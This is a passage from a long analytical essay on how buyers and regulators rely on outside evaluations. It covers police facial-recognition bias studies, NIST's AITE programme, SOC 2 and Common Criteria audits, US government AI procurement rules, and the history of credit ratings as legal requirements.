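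White volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks. If false matches fell evenly on everyone, the chance that none of the seven people was White would be 0.55^7, or about 1.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to NPL because it picks out the most striking pattern after the fact. Still, seven people are too few to conclude that the system treats all groups equally at 0.6.

The difference in recognition rates also narrowly missed statistical significance. The system recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

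NPL also tested searches made after an event, in which officers compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with police records. The correct person ranked first in every search, for every group. But NPL had taken most of the photographs itself, within a day or two of the reference pictures, and had generally retaken blurred ones. Mansfield warned that poorer images might not produce results as good. Under the report's terms, people may reproduce extracts only if they do not take them out of context.

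### How the police used the study

The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), correctly reported NPL's finding that differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings. But it also said there was "no demographic performance variation" in searches after an event, and left out the warning about poorer images. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police still had a similar account on a web page explaining that the images it searches typically come from CCTV, mobile phones and members of the public.

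The two forces said the study had given them the confidence to resume using the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. The chief constable of South Wales said the study confirmed that his force's use did not discriminate, Sims reported for a security magazine. Mansfield was more careful, telling a parliamentary committee that bias appeared at low thresholds (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*).

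Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes Pete Fussey, a professor who has reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, as saying that the force's claims about the absence of bias "are not substantiated by the facts in that report". Fussey is right about any general claim that the system is unbiased, but the force could soundly have claimed that the system produced no false matches in this test at 0.64.

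Essex Police then applied the result to a different product. Its equality assessment said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false matches were equitable at that level. But Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that NPL had established this for NEC's software, while Essex had bought Corsight's. A score of 0.6 can mean different things in two companies' software, just as 20 degrees means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Arconic did something similar when it used a 1997 test of a different panel, but nothing suggests the Essex officers knew they were relying on another product's result.

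Essex also repeated Corsight's claim that NIST had found the company's algorithm to be the least biased it had tested. According to Computer Weekly, NIST's public data did not support this. On one NIST measure, the worst-affected group had 113 times as many false matches as the least affected, and at least 21 other algorithms did better. The figure Essex quoted also came from one-to-one tests, although the police search a whole list of faces. Grother explained that if a company builds a search out of many one-to-one comparisons, the chance of a false match grows in proportion to the length of the list, though some companies build their searches differently.

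Corsight called the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not specify which facts it disputed. The company had earlier had a similar disagreement with the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested Corsight's software in 2022. Corsight advertised that it was "#1" however one looked at the results, and the department replied that it did not know what the claim referred to. The test's rules required companies to clear their claims with the department first.

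Essex had better evidence from its own deployments. By the time of the article, its cameras had scanned 1.7 million faces and produced one known false alert. That is a good reason to think false alerts were rare, but it doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed, or whether it missed some groups more than others.

### What later tests found

Essex eventually had its own software tested twice. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that NPL found a recognition rate of 89% with Corsight's threshold set at 55. A University of Cambridge study of paid actors walking past the Essex cameras found a rate of 50.7% at the same setting. Both found that false matches were very rare. The Cambridge team found that the system recognised Black participants and men more often than others, while NPL found no statistically significant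 difference between groups at that setting.

The test conditions probably explain much of the gap. NPL ran the software on its footage from London and Cardiff, which made the result comparable with NEC's. The Cambridge study used the equipment and streets that mattered to Essex. Someone choosing between two companies might prefer NPL's figure, but a police chief in Essex should care more about the Cambridge figure.

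To its credit, Essex paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. Yet Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that both studies "showed that the algorithm used performs at a high level", even though the system missed about half the people it was looking for. The force also says that NPL found no significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The published summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, gives the thresholds as 50, 55 and 63, and says only that the differences were not significant at 63 and at 55, the threshold the force chose.

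The old claims have been slow to disappear. In February 2026 Essex Police (2026) still listed the 2022 NIST results, "provided by supplier", as evidence in its equality assessment. Kent Police (2026) lists the same results in nearly the same words.

The most serious finding concerned the Cognitec algorithm that forces across Britain use to search the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of another NPL study said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, those circumstances included settings at which the system produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

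Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024, and at first they raised the threshold to address it. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. In this case the people responsible had understood the laboratory's findings and chose more leads over less bias.

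The Home Office points out that trained officers check every match before anyone acts on it, and police records showed no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. It has also changed how it buys the technology. It chose an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national service partly because of how it performed in the Home Office's own tests, and then had NPL test it too. This is slower than relying on a NIST ranking, but the results are more likely to apply to British police work.

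### NIST's new AI platform

In July 2026 NIST began a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests AI models on data that their developers have not seen. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tasks: reading measurements from tiny electronic devices called quantum dots, checking images of variations in the human genome, and spotting public emergencies in pictures. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard showing each model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in those scores.

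Companies will want to advertise a good score, and AITE's public documents do not say whether they may. The plan contains the usual disclaimer that naming a product is not an endorsement, but sets no limits on advertising. Participants must also accept a separate agreement, which may limit it. NIST's general rule against implied endorsement may also apply, though it has done little to restrain face-recognition companies.

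NIST has written much clearer rules for another of its programmes, which tests generative AI. Participants may not use NIST's name or mention their own rankings in commercial advertising. They may discuss their results publicly as long as they do not imply endorsement, and may republish NIST's charts unaltered. NIST could easily copy these terms into AITE's agreement, if it has not already done so.

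Readers may misunderstand the scores even if companies behave well. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as "focused on AI model safety analysis", but NIST's documents describe performance tests. A model could score highest at reading quantum-dot measurements and still give dangerous advice when asked.

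## How buyers come to rely on security audits and AI test reports

A company buying software can read and understand a tester's disclaimer and still rely on the report. Running its own tests would often cost more than it would save, and the vendor will usually provide a third party's report for free.

### What a buyer gains by testing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cost each buyer $500,000. Each buyer's expected loss is then $10,000. A competent test costs $40,000 and finds the flaw half the time, so it saves a buyer $5,000 on average, which is too little to justify paying for the test alone. But if 500 companies are considering the same product, sharing the results of one test would save them $2.5 million in total, at a cost of $80 each.

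The 500 companies could split the bill, but most don't know one another and each would rather let the others pay. The vendor deals with all of them, so it usually hires the tester and hands out the report. This is convenient, but it gives the vendor the same hold over the tester that the Gujarat factories had over their auditors.

Once one report exists, a buyer has even less reason to run a test. A second test that also catches half of all flaws would find half of those the first one missed, saving each buyer about $2,500 and all 500 together $1.25 million. Each further test saves half as much as the one before, so the sixth saves the group about $78,000 and the seventh about $39,000, slightly less than it costs. As a group, these buyers should therefore want six tests, though none of them would commission even one alone. Six is probably too many in practice, because it is the right number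 only if each test misses flaws independently of the others.

Reading the report is much cheaper than repeating the test. It might take a specialist half a day and cost $300, which is worth paying if there is even a 1-in-1,000 chance that it averts the $500,000 loss. So a buyer can justify not repeating the test on cost, but not leaving the report unread. A company with 1,000 suppliers, though, would have to spend $300,000 to read a report from each, and it may well send them a form instead.

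The manager who approves a purchase also has reason to want a report as protection. If the product fails, the manager can show the board the auditor's report, even if nobody ever opened it. Reading the report could weaken this protection, because a manager who knew about a problem on page 60 can't later claim to have been surprised by it.

In 2010, the magazine CFO reported that audit firms feared being blamed and sued for failures their reports had never covered. Joel Lanz, an accountant who worked with banks, told the magazine that many companies, especially smaller ones, did not check their vendors properly: "They take the easy way out." That is one practitioner's impression, and CFO gave no figures. A report may also give less protection than managers hope. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certification turns out to be flawed, the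 companies that relied on it may be liable.

### SAS 70 and SOC 2

The best-known security report began as a way for accountants to share work. When a company hired an outside firm to run its payroll, the company's auditors needed to know whether the payroll figures were reliable, but not every customer's auditors could visit the payroll firm. In the early 1990s the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) adopted a standard, SAS 70. According to ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), written for IT auditors, the standard let one auditor examine the payroll firm and report to all the others.

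A SAS 70 report covered only the controls that affected the customers' accounts. Controls are procedures such as requiring two people to approve a payment. The outside firm's managers chose which controls to include, and the auditor was not allowed to choose for them. In a Type I report, the auditor gave an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed, and in a Type II report, the auditor also tested whether they worked.

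In a release from the research firm Gartner, printed by InsuranceNewsNet as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security* (2010), the analyst Jay Heiser said a SAS 70 Type II report established only that a provider was performing the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate. But Gartner also said the report gave a very high degree of assurance about those controls. A customer's accountant, who knew which controls to look for, could make good use of it.

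Other people then began to ask for the reports. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on companies' financial controls, most firms required such vendors to have a SAS 70 audit, according to CFO. Vendors found that potential customers worried mainly about security, and that a SAS 70 report reassured them. Many large companies posted their reports online as what ISACA called a "seal of approval". NetSuite, which sold accounting software, said on its website that its SAS 70 "certification" meant customers' data was "always backed up and safely stored". When CFO asked about the claim, NetSuite quickly changed the text to say it had been through an in-depth audit of its controls.

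In 2011 the AICPA, hoping to end the confusion, replaced SAS 70 reports with three kinds of SOC report (SOC now stands for System and Organization Controls). SOC 1 kept SAS 70's financial purpose. SOC 2 covers security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing, and SOC 3 is a less detailed version of SOC 2 for the public. Chuck Landes, an AICPA vice president, expected the change to "help tremendously to clear up the marketplace". Dan Schroeder, an accountant who specialised in SAS 70, doubted that exaggerated marketing would stop unless businesspeople learned what the new terms meant.

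Schroeder was right. In a 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki was still explaining that "SOC 2 is not a certification."

For a SOC 2 report, the vendor's managers describe their system and state in writing that its controls are suitable. An independent accountant gives an opinion on those claims. A Type I opinion covers whether the description is fair and whether the controls, as designed, would meet the AICPA's criteria. A Type II opinion also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. The vendor designs its own controls and decides which of the five subjects the report covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the auditor as making sure "you are doing what you say you will do."

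Pawlicki said that the accountant gives the same level of assurance as in an audit of a company's accounts. A good Type II report is therefore strong evidence, but only about the controls and the months it covers. The phrase "SOC 2 certified" is wrong because there is no certificate and no single set of controls that every vendor must have. A vendor can also truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report even if the accountant concluded that its controls did not work.

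The AICPA has probably added to the confusion. According to its *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026), any vendor that has received a SOC report from a licensed accountant may display a logo. Trademarkregistration.app's copy of the trademark record lists the SOC 2 logo as a "certification mark", meant to certify that a vendor's controls meet professional standards. That term is partly a legal category for marks that an owner lets others use, and it doesn't turn an accountant's opinion into a certificate. But a buyer who sees the logo on a website is unlikely to check what the term means in trademark law.

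### How a report becomes a tick

Large buyers send suppliers a questionnaire. Many American universities use a shared one called HECVAT, and its third version asked suppliers whether they had undergone a SOC 2 audit. The supplier answers yes and may attach the report. Somebody at the university may read the report, but anyone who later looks only at the form will see just the "yes".

That answer leaves out almost everything the auditor wrote, including whether the report was Type I or Type II, which subjects it covered and when the period ended. It also omits the exceptions, which are the individual tests that a control failed. For example, an auditor might find that 3 of 25 former employees could still log in a week after they left. An auditor can list several exceptions like this and still give a favorable overall opinion.

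The "yes" can also hide work the buyer has to do. One myth in ISACA's *Common Myths of Service Organization Controls (SOC) Reports* is that a customer with a SOC report has nothing left to check. Some of a vendor's controls work only if the customer does its part. For example, a vendor may close a former employee's account within an hour, but only after the customer reports that the person has left.

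A pass can also be out of date within weeks. In September 2013 the retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard. That November, thieves who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's password began installing malicious software on Target's tills. They took the details of about 40 million cards. After the breach, Target's chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, said the company had met the standard in September.

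The breach does not prove that the assessors were careless, since they had looked at Target's systems two months earlier. In 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, said that investigators had yet to find a breached company that was complying with the standard when it was breached. If people always conclude from a breach that the company had stopped complying, no breach can count against the assessment. A shop's customers want to know whether their cards are safe, and a pass that somebody can cancel after a theft doesn't help them much.

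In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the startup Delve of faking evidence for its customers' security reports and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve, valued at $300 million, disputed the claims and said its reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates. Several customers announced that they were moving to its rivals. Fabrication and standard templates could each explain the similar wording, so the wording alone can't settle what Delve did.

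In her interview, Pawlicki described a wider problem of technology vendors that allegedly promise favorable opinions in advance and draft boilerplate reports for an accountant who took no part in the work. She added that most vendors hire credible firms, which is quite likely true, though the AICPA has an interest in saying so. A buyer who compared two suspicious reports might notice that they were identical, but couldn't do so after only ticking a box for each.

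### Certificates with disclaimers

A cautious buyer could insist on real certification, such as Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products. It is much closer to aircraft certification than any AI evaluation is. The developer hires an accredited laboratory to test its product against a written specification. A national body oversees the work, issues the certificate and can later withdraw it, as Canada's did with one company's devices in 2023.

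Even these certificates carry a disclaimer. Canada's cybersecurity agency, the Cyber Centre, writes in *Common Criteria* that a certification "is not an endorsement of the IT product" and implies no warranty. Italy's Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale prints nearly the same words on a certificate, which covers only one version of the product in the configuration that the laboratory tested.

Experienced buyers have seen "not an endorsement" on even the most rigorous security certificates. When the same words appear on a report of a few days of AI testing, buyers may reasonably take them for standard legal language. The disclaimer doesn't help them tell a rigorous certificate from a quick test, which makes it harder for AI testers to get their own warnings across.

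The certificate's scope is more informative, but buyers have to look it up. In March 2025 the Swedish company Clavister announced that its "AI-powered" firewall software had received a Common Criteria certificate. In June, Clavister (2025) clarified that the Security Target, the document that defines what a certificate covers, did not include the AI functions. The March announcement was accurate about the software, but someone buying it for the AI could easily have thought that a laboratory had examined the AI functions too.

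Relying on a certificate can lead buyers to choose the wrong version. Between May and October 2026, the Cyber Centre published six bulletins about security flaws in certified products from Citrix and Cisco. Each bulletin advised users to install a newer version and noted that this version had not been certified. A buyer who used only certified versions would have kept the flawed one. The Cyber Centre still recommends buying certified products because they reduce the risk of an attack, but it tells buyers not to base the whole decision on the certificate.

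### What government buyers ask AI vendors for

Buyers of AI can't ask for a comparable certificate of a model's safety, so they ask for documents and test results instead. The US government is a useful example because it publishes its purchasing rules.

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), announced on 18 March 2026, is about evaluation methods. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help agencies work out how to evaluate models in their everyday work on USAi, the platform where they can try them. It also promises guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA's notice adds that CAISI will help GSA select and interpret benchmarks, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies.

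Neither notice promises that CAISI will approve a model. This seems sensible, because CAISI knows how to test models and an agency knows what it wants to use one for. But GSA also wants the partnership to lower costs and move agencies to full deployment more quickly, and staff under pressure to hurry may well treat a completed checklist as permission. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, with 16 more due to join by the end of the year. Some of their staff may assume that a model on a government platform has passed a government test.

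The main rule on AI vendors' documents comes from the White House budget office and is about political bias. The office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. To check this, agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, its user guides, a way to report bad answers, and a model, system or data card. Vought notes that these cards often include benchmark scores. An agency that needs more can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests.

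Outside evaluations can reach a federal buyer's files without anyone asking for them. An agency that requests the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to check for bias will also receive METR's text, although METR was not testing for bias. In a footnote, Vought lets agencies also use the documents to choose between offers, provided they include relevant criteria when they invite bids. A test result could therefore help a vendor win a contract even though the tester never intended that use.

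Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the rule for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors know their models best, and an agency that asks for the test method as well as the score can at least look for obvious problems. But many agencies buy AI through resellers, and Vought concedes that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

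The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) told contracting officers to ask for both documents and testing in their invitations to bid. The documents include model documentation, a plan for testing bias, and security certifications, all of which a vendor could send as attachments. The invitations must also include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance. The system must go through validation tests for accuracy, bias, security flaws and robustness before anyone uses it, and vendors must later disclose important updates to the model.

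The thresholds are an improvement, because the buyer sets a pass mark for its own purpose before seeing any results. But the instructions on testing don't specify who must run the tests, so a hurried office might accept the vendor's own tests. The rules also exempt, for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

Private companies get similar advice, but even a writer who warns buyers not to rely on UK AISI can credit it with an endorsement it never gave. The business magazine Raconteur tells buyers that the institute does not assess how a model will affect a particular company or industry, and gives no guidance on how to deploy one safely. It recommends that buyers keep doing their own checks, watch for changes in the model and tighten their contracts. This advice is sound, but the same article says that the institute may filter out the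 truly bad models and "can provide a 'trusted vendor' stamp", which it does not do.

### When relying on a shared test makes sense

Sharing tests is often the right thing to do. Having 25 agencies repeat the same hacking test on the same model would be wasteful, and most of them would do it worse than CAISI. When GSA launched USAi in 2025, it said that agencies could test AI there "without duplicating resources". In the example at the start, the shared test cost each buyer $80 and saved each of them $5,000.

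The shared test remains a bargain only for flaws that all the buyers share. Suppose half of each buyer's $10,000 expected loss comes from its own set-up, such as a hospital's decision to connect a model to patients' records. The shared test then saves each buyer only $2,500 and doesn't reduce the $5,000 expected loss from set-up. A $40,000 test of that set-up would still be too expensive, but a trial on the buyer's own documents might cost $1,000 and catch half of these problems, which would save $2,500. A careful buyer should therefore use the shared report for the flaws it covers and pay for a small trial of its own set-up.

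Buyers also need to be using what the tester tested, which for AI means the same version of the model with the same safeguards. If a flaw turns up later, somebody has to tell every buyer. The Cyber Centre's bulletins do this for certified products, but buyers get no such notice from an AI tester that publishes a report and moves on to the next model.

Buyers who share one test also share its mistakes. In the example, there is a 1% chance that the product has the flaw and the test misses it, in which case all 500 buyers would lose $500,000 each, or $250 million in total. The risk to any single buyer is the same as if it had commissioned the test alone. But a government whose agencies all use the same product should worry about all of them failing together, and should probably pay for a second test.

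FedRAMP, the US government's shared review for cloud services, is an example of a weak shared check. In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, despite years of concern about its security. In late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers had written of a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", largely because Microsoft had not supplied detailed enough documents. Two outside assessors had recommended the product, but ProPublica points out that the companies under review pay such assessors. A spokesperson for the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, defended the programme and said it now has stronger oversight.

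ProPublica reported that FedRAMP attached what amounted to a "buyer beware" notice to the authorisation. The notice was honest, and an agency with a large security team could have acted on it. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, as ProPublica also reported, and that is a large part of why they depend on FedRAMP.

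## How credit ratings went from opinion to legal requirement

Credit ratings began as an optional aid, as SOC 2 reports are for software buyers. But over the past century, American regulators wrote ratings into so many rules that banks, funds and insurers often had to use them, regardless of their own opinion of the ratings.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale from AAA down to D, which means default, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "junk". The agencies tell readers that a rating is not advice to buy, sell or hold. A rating can't serve as such advice because it ignores price, and even a AAA bond can be a poor purchase if it costs too much. Still, a rating is closer to a verdict than most AI test reports are, because it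 sums up a borrower on a scale that investors know.

### How ratings entered the rules

John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and published the ratings in manuals that he sold to investors. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) traces the first formal rule based on ratings to 1931. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at the purchase price but made them write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds. Bond prices were collapsing that year, so a BBB rating could spare a bank from reporting a loss.

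In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned banks from buying speculative bonds, referring them to "recognized rating manuals" for a definition. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues counted as speculative. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that the agencies' records did not justify giving them such power. In a speech that May, the Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, replied that there was "no intention" of delegating the banks' responsibility to the rating services, and that a bank had not done its duty merely by looking up a rating.

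O'Connor's speech was a disclaimer from the regulator itself, but it seems to have made little difference. Two years later, a writer on bond ratings observed that dealers could almost never sell banks bonds rated below BBB. Borrowers also had a new reason to get a rating before selling their bonds, whereas agencies had previously rated bonds after the sale. The ruling immediately made ratings much more valuable without giving the agencies any new information about the bonds.

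The next big step came in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a change it had proposed in 1973. Brokers must hold capital in case their investments lose value, and the SEC let them hold less against highly rated bonds. Because brokers might have looked for an agency that would give any bond a top rating, the SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It did not define the term, but in practice it recognised the established agencies, and newcomers found it very hard to join them.

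Other regulators used the category in hundreds of rules. Money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts, could buy a rated security only if it had one of the top two short-term ratings. Insurers and, later, banks in many countries had to hold more capital against lower-rated investments. Pension funds and city treasurers set minimum ratings in their own investment policies.

Private contracts also came to rely on ratings, through clauses called "rating triggers". Two firms that trade derivatives may agree, for example, that either must hand over more collateral if an agency downgrades it. This can make a downgrade partly self-fulfilling, because the firm has to find cash just when lenders have become nervous about it. The insurer AIG had many such contracts, and when the agencies downgraded it on 15 September 2008, it owed its trading partners billions of dollars more in collateral.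 The US government stepped in the next day with an $85 billion loan.

None of these steps required the agencies to become more accurate, and the SEC's 1975 rule may have made them less so. Among companies with the same Moody's rating, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard found that those rated after the rule were more likely to default or run into serious trouble than those rated before it. The economy also changed in the 1970s, so the comparison can't prove that the rule caused the difference, but it gives no sign that official recognition improved the ratings.

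### Partnoy's regulatory licence

Partnoy has an explanation for how ratings could become more important without becoming more informative. It starts from the common view that a rating agency depends on its reputation. When no rule mentions ratings, an agency has only information to sell, and investors will ignore it if it is often wrong.

If a rule lets banks buy only bonds rated BBB or better, a borrower will pay for a BBB rating even when investors already know everything the agency knows. Partnoy calls the value that the rule gives the rating a "regulatory license". If the regulator also accepts ratings from only a few agencies, those agencies can charge high prices with little risk of being undercut. They can also become less accurate without losing customers, because they depend more on the regulator's approval than on investors' trust.

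To show that the argument applies beyond bonds, Partnoy imagines a company called Upton Sinclair, Inc. that grades meat. As long as shoppers can ignore its grades, the company has to be honest. If the government then allows people to buy only Grade A meat, and lets only a few approved companies award that grade, Upton can give a Grade A to meat full of fat and filler as long as the government doesn't withdraw its approval.

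Some people in the industry had similar worries. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, blamed regulators' use of ratings for a "chronic sickness" in the rating business, even though his company profited greatly from the rules.

The argument fits the period after 1975 better than the 1930s. Partnoy concedes that the 1930s rules named no particular agencies and so gave none of them market power. Both periods also followed waves of defaults, when frightened investors might have wanted more ratings even without the rules. The claim that accuracy will slip is the least certain, because an agency that became too careless could lose its recognition or provoke Congress.

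The main reply is that ratings do carry information. A study of American corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943, which Partnoy himself cites, found that about 10% of the debt Moody's rated Aaa (its version of AAA) defaulted, compared with more than 40% of the debt it rated Ba, just below investment grade. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) answers that anyone who followed market prices and the news could produce ratings that matched defaults. That may be true of a professional investor, but a town treasurer with no analysts could still find it useful to have someone else do the work.

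### What official status is worth

The price of a highly rated bond reflects both the information in the rating and the legal advantages that come with it, and their effects are usually hard to separate. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a case in which only the legal advantages changed.

The Canadian agency DBRS had been rating companies for years when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Its ratings were already public, so investors learned nothing new about the companies, but the ratings now counted for regulatory purposes. Kisgen and Strahan compared how bond yields changed afterwards for companies that DBRS rated more favourably than the other recognised agencies did and for companies that it rated less favourably. A bond's yield is the return investors demand, so a lower yield means cheaper borrowing for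 the company.

A DBRS rating one notch higher was associated with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in a company's borrowing costs, which would save nearly $2 million a year on $500 million of debt.

Recognition lowered yields mainly for companies that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did. The effect was larger near the border between investment grade and junk, where an extra notch can open a bond to many more buyers. If yields had fallen because recognition persuaded investors that DBRS was good at its job, its unfavourable ratings should have raised yields about as much as its favourable ones lowered them. This pattern is good evidence that a rating has a legal value separate from its information. It doesn't show that ratings contain no information, because the study was designed to hold the information constant.

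### Issuer payment and ratings shopping

Until around 1970, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. The agencies then began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. This made ratings free to everyone else, but it also gave the agencies customers who wanted high ratings.

An issuer can also shop for a rating by asking several agencies what rating they would give and hiring the one with the highest. This biases published ratings upward even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each independently have an equal chance of rating a bond one notch too high, exactly right or one notch too low. The highest of their three ratings will be too high 19 times in 27 and too low only once in 27, so if the issuer publishes only that rating, it will be two-thirds of a notch too high on average.

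Requiring the issuer to publish two of the three ratings could remove this bias if investors went by the lower one. The issuer would publish the two highest, so investors would be using the middle rating, which is right on average. The rule would not help if the agencies had already become more lenient to avoid losing the business.

Shopping and leniency mattered most for securities made from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the payments into slices, called tranches. The safest tranche was paid first and usually got a AAA rating, while the lower tranches took the first losses and were harder to sell. Banks therefore pooled many of the lower tranches into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those up in the same way, and much of the result was again rated AAA.

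Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crash of 2008. Its staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. According to the commission's final report, Moody's rated about 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded.

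A downgrade does not always lead to a loss. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only about 2.3% of their value to defaults by the end of 2013. Their figures did not cover CDOs, which did much worse. But investors had bought these securities because they were supposed to be almost free of risk, and many had borrowed heavily against them. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It noted that investors had often relied on the ratings blindly, and that some had been required to use them.

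It is harder to say how much of this was due to issuer payment. Documents from a later lawsuit, which Partnoy describes, show that a Morgan Stanley executive pressured S&P into raising one rating from BBB to single-A. An S&P analyst on the same deal wrote that there was "no science behind" the numbers the ratings were based on. But issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up much better. The mortgage ratings also relied on poor models, which underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. A few banks brought the agencies a huge number of mortgage deals, so their threats to go elsewhere probably influenced the agencies more than threats from a company that sold bonds once a year.

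### Congress tries to remove the licence

Some economists wanted regulators to treat ratings as opinions again. White (2009) told the Senate that regulators should end ratings' "force of law" and let professional investors decide which advice to trust. Congress largely agreed, and Section 939A of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge credit risk.

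Another part of the act, section 939G, tried to make the rating agencies legally responsible for their ratings. A company that sells securities to the public must file documents with the SEC. Any expert whose opinion appears in them must consent in writing to being named, and can be liable if the opinion is misleading. An SEC rule had exempted the recognised rating agencies from both the consent requirement and the liability, and Congress abolished the exemption.

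The agencies responded by refusing consent. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Another SEC rule required sellers of asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from pools of loans) to disclose a rating in those documents if the sale depended on it, and now they couldn't do so without the agency's consent.

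Ford's finance company was trying to sell $1.08 billion of bonds backed by car loans, but the sale stalled the day after the Dodd-Frank Act became law. Ford wrote to the SEC that day. Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) notes that the SEC's staff immediately promised not to recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. The promise was meant to last six months, but in November the agencies were still refusing to let issuers include their ratings, and the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended it "pending further notice".

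The SEC had a practical reason to give way. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* quoted an industry representative as saying the whole public market for these securities would otherwise have closed in late January. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining a reform Congress had just passed. Nobody knows whether the market would have closed for long, or whether some agency would have accepted liability to win the business, because the SEC did not wait to find out. The SEC's no-action letter was still in effect in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the commission to withdraw it.

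The outcome was rather perverse, because investors still saw the ratings elsewhere and relied on them, but the ratings no longer appeared in the one document for which the agencies could have been held liable. The agencies had long maintained, including in court, that ratings were only opinions, and they had now shown that they would rather stop a sale than accept liability for those opinions as experts.

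### Reliance since 2010

Section 939A has had more success, but only in some areas. Banks may still consult ratings, but they must also make and document their own assessment of whether a borrower can pay. In 2015 the SEC removed minimum ratings from its rule for money market funds, and a fund's board must now decide for itself that an investment "presents minimal credit risks". Insurance regulators had already replaced ratings with outside estimates of likely losses for mortgage securities. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) examined that change.

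In 2017, Partnoy still found ratings throughout the law. Federal loans for highways and water projects required investment-grade ratings, and in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission had adopted a new rule with a minimum rating of BBB-. Dodd-Frank did not cover state law. Many investors also kept minimum ratings in their own policies, though no federal rule required it. In late 2015 CalPERS, the huge Californian pension fund, added a provision that accepted outside ratings only from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

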